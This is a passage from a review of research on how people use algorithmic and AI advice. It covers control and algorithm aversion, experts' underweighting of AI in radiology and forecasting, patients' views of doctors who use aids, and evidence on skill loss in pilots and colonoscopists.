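Moving every estimate two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. Preferring the adjustable model could still be sensible, because people can leave its estimates alone. But such a small advantage should sway only those who were almost undecided, and it raised the share of people who chose the model by 21 percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care little about how much.

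People also want this control when the estimates come from another person. In a further experiment, some participants could choose to use an algorithm's estimates and others could choose to use another person's. Letting participants change the estimates by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to hand a decision over completely to anyone. This fits the autonomy claim, that it matters who decides, better than the idea that people especially dislike algorithms.

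A third study, with 818 online workers, tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how well they had done with it. For the first ten estimates, the researchers assigned them to use the model unchanged, to adjust it by up to 10 percentiles or to adjust it freely. Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more estimates. In every group, over 80% chose to use the model in some way. People who had been able to adjust the model were more likely to choose to use it unchanged (30%) than those who had not (12%). But those who had not been able to adjust it had made no estimates of their own, so they had not discovered how hard the task was.

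An earlier draft of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues reports that learning about their errors made people less satisfied and confident only if they could not adjust the model. If so, giving people some control over a tool might prevent the usual reaction to its errors. The later version leaves this result out of the main paper because participants had also read about two other methods before giving their second ratings, which could have changed their answers.

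People given limited control also lost little accuracy. In the second round of the third study, those who could change the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People had chosen their own methods, so these groups may have differed in other ways too.

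Bohlen and colleagues repeated the test with their bicycle model and got a similar result. Of the people who could not adjust the model, 51.1% chose it, compared with 73.9% of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Control therefore had an effect of about 23 percentage points, much larger than the four points for transparency in the same experiment. But the uncertainty ranges for the two effects overlap, so the experiment suggests but does not prove that control matters more.

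It is less clear how this would work for professionals, who often know things that a model doesn't. The draft by Dietvorst and colleagues cites research by Fildes and others, which found that experts in supply-chain companies improved accuracy when they made large changes to an algorithm's forecasts, but that their small changes were unnecessary. A tight limit would have allowed only the small changes. Many outputs are also hard to adjust by a small amount. A doctor can lower a recommended dose by 5%, but if software classifies a scan as showing a tumour, she can only agree or disagree.

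### Measuring the feeling of control

Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much control people had but did not measure participants' sense of agency. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but they may answer by working out who did what. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure based on intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras discovered, as *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) explains. The interval between a movement and its result seems shorter to people when they move voluntarily than when a similar involuntary movement comes before the same result. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

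Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this measure to a simulated aircraft. The 13 participants, from a French aerospace laboratory, had no particular expertise in flying. They watched the aircraft follow its route and had to change its heading when another aircraft was in the way. There were four levels of automation:

- The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out.
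- The system chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
- The system chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The system did everything, and the participant watched.

A message then appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. Their average estimates increased with each step up in automation, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as a gradual loss of the sense of agency. After each block of trials, participants also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and these ratings fell with each step up in automation.

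At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button and waited for the same message, but they had done different amounts of work beforehand. Choosing and setting the heading therefore seems to contribute to the sense of agency, and pressing a button to approve a machine's decision may not fully replace it. This could matter for professional tools that ask a person to confirm an output.

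The timing evidence has some weaknesses. At the highest level of automation, participants had no button to press, so they timed the delay from a light and a sound. The level of automation made no clear difference when the delay was 0.75 seconds. Researchers also disagree about what the measure captures. *Intentional binding without intentional action* argues that the interval can seem shorter even when nobody has acted intentionally. If so, the effect may partly reflect a perceived link between a cause and its result, regardless of who was responsible.

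The experiment also gave participants no opportunity to refuse the automation. It shows that people feel less like the cause of an action when a machine does more of the work, but they may not mind. A study would have to measure both sense of agency and use to find out whether sense of agency affects use.

Le Goff, Rey and colleagues suggest in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* that telling operators what a system is about to do could restore their sense of control and make them more willing to accept its actions. If so, explanations might increase use by making people feel more in control, and opacity and loss of control would be partly the same problem.

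### The missing test with professionals

These experiments provide stronger evidence that lack of control causes people to refuse a tool than that opacity does. Many people who would otherwise have declined a model used it when they could change its output even slightly. Students given an explanation came to trust a program whose mistakes they had seen, but seeing how the bicycle model worked had no clear effect on whether people chose it.

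Neither result came from professionals doing their own work. The online workers in the second adjustment study could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents and faced no legal liability for a bad estimate. Doctors might want more control than those workers did, because doctors are responsible for the result. They might also care less about being able to make trivial changes, because they can tell when a change makes no difference. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Berberian and colleagues ask whether pilots feel in control of their aircraft, but they did not test any pilots.

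The experiments on explanations tested how well doctors made diagnoses with AI advice in front of them. The radiologists could disagree with GPT-4 on any case, but they could not switch it off, so their main alternative to using its advice was to ignore it. They often agreed with correct diagnoses even without much explanation, so there is little sign that opacity was driving them away. Their agreement is also weak evidence of what they would do on a busy ward, where reading 190 words of reasoning for each patient takes time and radiologists have their own ways of questioning a tool.

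A hospital could test the opacity claim by giving all its doctors the same tool, adding explanations for a random half of them, and letting everyone stop using it whenever they liked. It could test control the same way, by letting some doctors adjust the output. Several months later, the hospital would need to count who was still using the tool and check whether those who had stopped were making worse decisions without it.

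## Experiments on how much weight experts give to good advice

A doctor may ignore an opaque tool because she cannot see the reasons for its advice, or because experts give little weight to any advice. Some of the best evidence for the second explanation comes from decision aids that are too simple to be opaque.

### Experts and simple rules

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, tested people's knowledge of baseball and then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting statistics and his team's final position. The researchers also told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision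 Aid Neglect*, report that people who scored low on the baseball test followed this rule more often than people who scored high, and so identified more of the winners. The high scorers were nonetheless more confident in their answers.

Everyone could see exactly how the rule worked, so opacity can't explain why the knowledgeable group neglected it. Confidence is a plausible explanation, but baseball fans may simply have enjoyed working out the answers themselves.

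Professionals neglect simple aids too. Sieck and Arkes cite a formula for detecting acute heart disease that emergency doctors used for only 2.8% of patients once its use became voluntary. In another study, only two of 91 auditors who rated bonds consistently used a formula based on three financial ratios. In a survey of US emergency doctors, 96% knew of the Ottawa ankle rule, an aid for diagnosing fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. Effort may explain some of this neglect, since a doctor has to stop and apply a formula that nobody requires her to use.

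To test whether overconfidence causes such neglect, Sieck and Arkes asked students to judge from five facts whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. The students could look at the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they performed worse than the equation. Telling them the right answers did not reduce their overconfidence. In the third experiment, students received more intensive feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. They became less overconfident, relied on the equation more and made better judgments, as Lee and Moray's theory predicts. The experiment shows that overconfidence can cause neglect, but because the participants were students, it does not show that expertise causes overconfidence.

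### Forecasts by national security professionals

Logg et al. (2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online workers. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for one business event and two geopolitical events. They then saw advice, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and made a second estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

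*weight on advice* = (*second estimate* − *first estimate*) / (*advice* − *first estimate*)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and moves to 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The online workers gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The professionals gave advice from either source less than the 0.3 that is typical in research on advice, so their resistance was not specific to algorithms. Logg et al. also cite research in which practising lawyers gave advice about a verdict less weight than law students did.

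When the advice came from people, the professionals and the online workers made about equally accurate forecasts. When it came from an algorithm, the online workers were more accurate, because the professionals had mostly ignored it. This difference is hard to generalise from, because it comes from three forecasts and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. The advice gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December.

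Two of the four tasks had nothing to do with national security, and the main comparison pooled all four. It therefore can't show whether the professionals resisted advice only on subjects they knew well, or whether they trusted their own judgment about everything.

### Chest X-rays and a Bayesian benchmark

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much weight professionals gave to advice in their own field and how much it deserved. Their 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, read old chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. There were four conditions:

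- The radiologist saw only the X-ray.
- She also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality.
- She saw the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.
- She saw the X-ray, the AI's estimates and the history.

Radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad types of abnormality, cloudy areas in the lungs and problems with the heart and the centre of the chest. To judge accuracy, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to read the same X-rays with the clinical histories. They counted an abnormality as present if the average of these five radiologists' probabilities was above 50%.

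Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and fell when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects cancelled out. Radiologists were also about 4% slower when they used the AI.

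A Bayesian, meaning someone who combines evidence exactly as probability theory requires, would never expect to do worse with extra information. Agarwal and colleagues described how far radiologists departed from this ideal with an equation:

*log odds after seeing the AI* = *b* × *evidence from the AI* + *d* × *log odds from her own reading*

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the AI's output when the finding is present divided by its probability when the finding is absent. For a Bayesian, *b* and *d* are both 1. The researchers knew each radiologist's probability with and without the AI. To work out what the AI's output should have added, they trained a statistical model to predict the five experts' verdict from the AI's estimates and the radiologist's unaided ones. They then found the values of *b* and *d* that best matched what radiologists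 did. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an output that is nine times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. If this evidence is independent of hers, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would reach only 34%.

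But the AI's evidence usually isn't independent of the radiologist's, because both come from the same X-ray. If the AI is mostly responding to a shadow that she has already taken into account, its output might justify only doubling the odds. The right answer would then be 33%, and her 34% would be almost right. The equation fits best when it assumes that radiologists ignore this overlap and treat the AI's evidence as independent. In a version that allows for the overlap, *b* is 0.53, so they still underweight the AI, but by less.

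Ignoring the overlap can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a finding, and the AI gives a probability of 30% for an X-ray where she sees an obvious cloudy patch. The 30% should make her less sure of the finding, because the AI would be expected to give a higher probability when the patch is obvious. If she considers the 30% alone, it seems to support the finding because it is above 10%. In 22.5% of the readings, treating the AI as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction, and in those readings the AI made them less accurate.

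Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who gives too little weight to advice, but makes no other mistake, will still do at least as well with it as without it. Discounting the AI's advice therefore explains why the radiologists gained less than they could have, but not why they sometimes did worse with it. Urging them to trust the AI more could increase the harm if they kept double-counting evidence that both they and the AI had used. A tool that showed which part of the image had influenced its output might help them recognise this overlap, but the experiment did not test this.

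Dislike of the AI is an unlikely explanation. Before they started, the radiologists saw its test results and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Fear of liability is also a poor explanation. If that fear had made the radiologists unwilling to rule anything out, they would have revised their estimates only upwards, but they lowered them when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely.

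The experiment had no novices, so it can't show that expertise caused the underweighting. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same tendency both in a separate experiment and in the radiologists' data, which suggests it is not peculiar to radiologists. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to examine who gained most from the AI, this time across 15 findings. Average accuracy rose by only 0.52 percentage points. Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI gained less from it than others whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more.

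These radiologists were also new to this AI, and radiologists may discount an AI's advice less as they use it more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in routine hospital practice rejected 30% of an AI's positive findings at first but 12% by the second year.

### What experts know that a tool doesn't

Experts often defend their caution by saying that they have information about a case that the tool lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced radiologists' error by 4.0%. Radiologists can also add useful information when they have only the image. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), eight algorithms were about as good as radiologists at detecting a partly collapsed lung. But the algorithms could not distinguish between the patients in one group, nearly 30%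 of the total, and radiologists' readings could improve the predictions for that group.

This defence justifies keeping radiologists involved, but it doesn't justify how little weight they gave the AI. The Bayesian benchmark they fell short of already accounts for what a radiologist knows, because it uses her own estimate as well as the AI's.

The defence is stronger as an argument for sometimes working without the tool. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists behaved. If missing a finding was harmful enough, the best arrangement sent 51% of cases to a radiologist, mostly without showing her the AI's estimate, and left the rest to the AI alone. A radiologist who ignores the AI when it is unsure may therefore be using it well, although she would do better if she could correctly combine its estimate with her own judgement.

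### Doctors with a chatbot

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors worked through written cases and were scored on their diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The 16-point gap between the model and the doctors who could use it still matters, because a better model would widen the gap if doctors kept using it in the same way. But the gap doesn't measure how much of the model's good advice they rejected. The doctors could consult a chatbot but weren't given a finished diagnosis to accept or reject, and some may have asked it too little. When Spitzer and colleagues showed radiologists GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning, the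 radiologists' accuracy improved. Doctors can also trust a model too much. Sánchez describes another trial in which incorrect advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had received training in AI.

Specialists clearly benefit from some tools. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings. In a colonoscopy trial, software that marks possible growths raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor can check each suggestion by looking at the marked spot, which she couldn't do with a bare probability, so she can accept a good suggestion without having to trust the software's judgment over her own.

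### The cadets who seemed to reject good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* appears to show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. In the experiment, 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education used the shapes of aircraft's wings and tails to decide whether the aircraft were friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of them, and the public did so in 9.0%.

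The 45% figure is probably misleading, because its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds overall, which suggests about 520 easier rounds with advice. The researchers' percentages are shares of 516, nearly the same number.

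A rough correction for the cadets' own accuracy suggests that they missed a lot of good advice but were much more likely to accept advice when it was right than when it was wrong. The AI was right in 258 rounds, about half of the total, and cadets changed their first answer in 29 of these. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time. If they did as well in the experiment, correct advice contradicted them only about 59 times, and they accepted it in about half of those cases. Wrong advice would have contradicted a correct answer about 199 times, and they accepted it 20 times, or 10%.

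The design also treats reluctance to change one's mind as aversion to algorithms. Someone who always keeps her first answer will reject all advice that contradicts it, whether the advice is right or wrong. The cadets changed their answers about as rarely for a human analyst (6.1% of the time) as for an AI (6.5%). They did so more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%), which is sensible. The cadets were 22 on average and not yet experts, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of long experience.

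### Expertise across 45 medical studies

In medicine, the evidence that expertise makes people discount AI is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Of the 11 that examined how expertise affected decisions, four found that experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship. The evidence on attitudes was more consistent. In four out of five studies, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful. Experts may therefore be more sceptical of AI than novices without always acting on that scepticism.

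AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Experts' smaller gains in those six studies don't prove that they rejected good advice, because they may have made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were less confident in their own. This fits the idea that self-confidence matters more than expertise, which would explain why expertise has inconsistent effects.

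Caution also protects experts from bad advice. In two of the studies, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect recommendations. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) similarly found that doctors who were not radiologists relied more on AI than radiologists did and were more easily misled by its errors. Whether caution helps overall depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the expert. Many experiments, including the one at West Point, include far more wrong advice than a good tool would give, which makes caution look wiser than it would be in practice.

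### What patients think of doctors who use an aid

An expert may value a tool's advice but avoid using the tool because of how that would look to others. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, gave students and patients descriptions of a doctor who made a diagnosis with or without a computer aid. Both groups thought the doctor who used no aid was the better diagnostician. Medical students, whose views may be closer to those of a doctor's colleagues, agreed. This supports the assumption behind Weitzner's model, in which workers override a good algorithm to protect their reputations.

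A more recent experiment instead found a penalty for disagreeing with AI. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine receiving lung cancer scan results. Participants read a report from a radiologist alone or from a radiologist and an AI, and rated the radiologist out of 10.

| What the participant read | Average rating of the radiologist |
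|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 7.55 |
| Radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | 7.58 |
| Radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | 6.82 |

Only the last rating differed reliably from the others. Participants were also less willing to follow that radiologist's recommendation (48% chose to, compared with 63% when there was no AI). Attitudes may have changed since 2007, but the two studies also described different situations. Madanay's radiologist gave a separate opinion alongside the AI's, so participants had no reason to think she depended on it.

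The scans were imagined, and real patients may care more about how a doctor explains the disagreement. If real patients do react as the participants did, a radiologist whose patients can see the AI's result has a reason to order a test she thinks is unnecessary. Concern for her reputation could then make her follow the AI's alarms too often, even if she gives the AI too little weight when forming her own opinion.

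## Measurements of skill after working with automation

The best-known tests of Bainbridge's prediction that automation erodes skill involve airline pilots and doctors who perform colonoscopies.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually does, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

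Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) found more loss of skill in hand-flying itself. When airline pilots flew an approach by hand, long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots use automation heavily, but they also make fewer landings each month, so automation may not be the whole cause. The findings of both studies can be true if pilots' hand-flying becomes less precise long before it becomes inadequate.

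Both studies tested pilots who had already used automation for years, and neither had earlier scores for comparison. Neither study could show whether pilots with weaker skills later used the autopilot more or less.

### Four clinics in Poland

Scores from before automation are easier to find in colonoscopy, because clinics already record how often doctors find adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the records of four Polish clinics that installed AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial of AI for cancer screening, so the software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others.

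The main analysis compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, on days when the software was off. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

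The adenoma detection rate was 28.4% before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The clinics differed a lot.

| Clinic | Detection before AI | Detection after, without AI | Change in points |
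|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it could explain the average fall only if the earlier months had been unusually good across the four clinics as a whole.

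The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's fall could be due to chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall.

### Other explanations for the fall

Much else changed in the same months, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the software. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

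In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the colonoscopy totals exclude the screening colonoscopies that the clinics had stopped doing, so the doctors' workload may have risen much less than the totals did.

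Differences between the earlier and later patients are harder to rule out as an explanation. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary of the study, Zhou (2025) thinks that differences between the two groups probably still affected the result.

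The two periods also fell in different seasons, the first mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so it could not show whether detection was falling anyway.

Zhou also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to colonoscopy without AI. The trial's random assignment was meant for screening patients, but the patients in this study had come for diagnosis and were examined with or without AI according to that day's schedule. This is nearly as good as random assignment if nobody booked patients with the schedule in mind. But even perfect randomisation in the second period would not make those patients comparable with the ones who came before the software was introduced.

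Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is no better than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, so the expected rate was about 34%. Detection was therefore lower than expected with AI as well as without it. A change in the patients would explain both shortfalls, but so would doctors having begun to look less carefully whether or not the software was on.

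Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, randomised trials exaggerate how much AI helps, because they usually compare colonoscopy with AI to colonoscopy without it. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

### Lost ability or less effort

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. Osmani doubts that people with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the results and attributed them partly to over-reliance.

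Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would help to settle this, but the clinics had none. A hurried inspection lowers detection even when the doctor's ability to spot growths hasn't declined. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marks might also search the screen less when they work without AI.

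In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favorable interpretation of the results that they call skill reallocation. Once software reliably spots growths, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. But nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else.

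Detection of the most serious lesions did not fall. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm. In the review, Sánchez classes this kind of evidence as a "signal", meaning that it rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating.

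### Tests in Norway, Japan and the United States

Mori also took part in the closest thing to a replication so far. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than those with an adenoma, so they needed no laboratory results.

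| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was available. After it was removed, neither group was reliably better or worse than before it was introduced. Between the first and last phases, detection fell for six of the 13 doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

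The experienced doctors are the relevant comparison with the Polish study, but their result is less reassuring than the averages suggest. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to erode their skills. The less experienced group's final phase came about 17 months after its first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors in that group performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

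Pedersen and colleagues think both studies could be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be strongest while people alternate between working with and without the tool, and fade once they stop using it. If so, the effect looks more like a habit than a lost skill. Longer use might still do lasting damage, but neither study tested that.

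In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied three years of colonoscopies at one Japanese centre, which installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether performance is drifting up or down. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI was installed kept up a higher rate, and those who had started lower showed no significant change.

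The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats this result as the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors and may teach them something. It notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. It contrasts the result with a fall found in a Polish study, which it describes as greatest among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included no inexperienced doctors.

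The evidence against a steady decline in skill is fairly good. The evidence that AI improved doctors' skill is weaker, because each doctor's colleagues had the same access to AI and doctors can improve over three years without it. Pedersen and colleagues also raise the second objection.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese figures and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients in the two groups may have differed in some way that the matching missed. The comparison concerns how well doctors work with AI, so it does not directly show whether they become less skilled at working without it.

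The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), has the same limitation. It covers hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the main figures. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without them. Comparing the two groups accounts for seasonal and other general changes, which the Polish study could not do.

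But the 54.9% is an average over all colonoscopies at facilities where a device was available, so it could hide a loss of unaided skill. For example, doctors might have used the device in 80% of procedures and found adenomas in 57% of those. An unaided rate of 46.5% in the other procedures, more than four points below where it started, would still give an overall rate of 54.9% (0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 46.5). The study shows that any loss was too small to cancel the benefit while the devices were available. To measure the loss itself, researchers would have to record detection rates with the devices switched off.

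### Skills that trainees never acquire

According to Calafiore, an editorial published with the veterans' study warned that trainees could come to rely too heavily on AI, and that it could hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it.

The limited evidence from colonoscopy points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors trained with AI to three trained without it. All six had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss.

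Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The doctors took about a minute longer over the inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. The opposite habit might explain the fall among experienced Polish doctors, who used software from the same product line.

The study included only six doctors, so one of them can shift the results considerably, however many patients they saw. If one doctor in a group of three finds adenomas in 16 percentage points more of her patients than the other two do, she raises the group's average by more than five points. Differences of that size are plausible, since Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%. The study also looked back at doctors who had already trained, and it does not report randomly assigning them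 to AI.

How doctors learn to spot a growth may also be a poor guide to how they learn to diagnose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* covers diagnostic reasoning and excludes purely perceptual tasks. It argues that doctors build a mental picture of each disease by working out what distinguishes it from similar ones, and that trainees may never form that picture if AI does this work for them. The danger could be greatest in ambiguous cases, because AI offers the most help there. The colonoscopy results neither support this hypothesis nor count much against it.

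### Whether losing skill makes anyone stop

A doctor would have to notice that AI was eroding her skill before she could give it up for that reason, and chance variation in her results can hide the decline. If her true detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as the Polish average did, and she performed 100 colonoscopies in each period, she would still have a nearly one-in-five chance of finding adenomas in at least as many patients as before.

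A doctor is most likely to compare her current results with and without AI, and that comparison could mislead her. In the second period, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. From those figures alone, a doctor would have concluded that the software was helping. She would have needed the older figure of 28.4% to see that she might once have done at least as well without it. If the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was a real loss of skill, it would have given her a reason to keep using the software.

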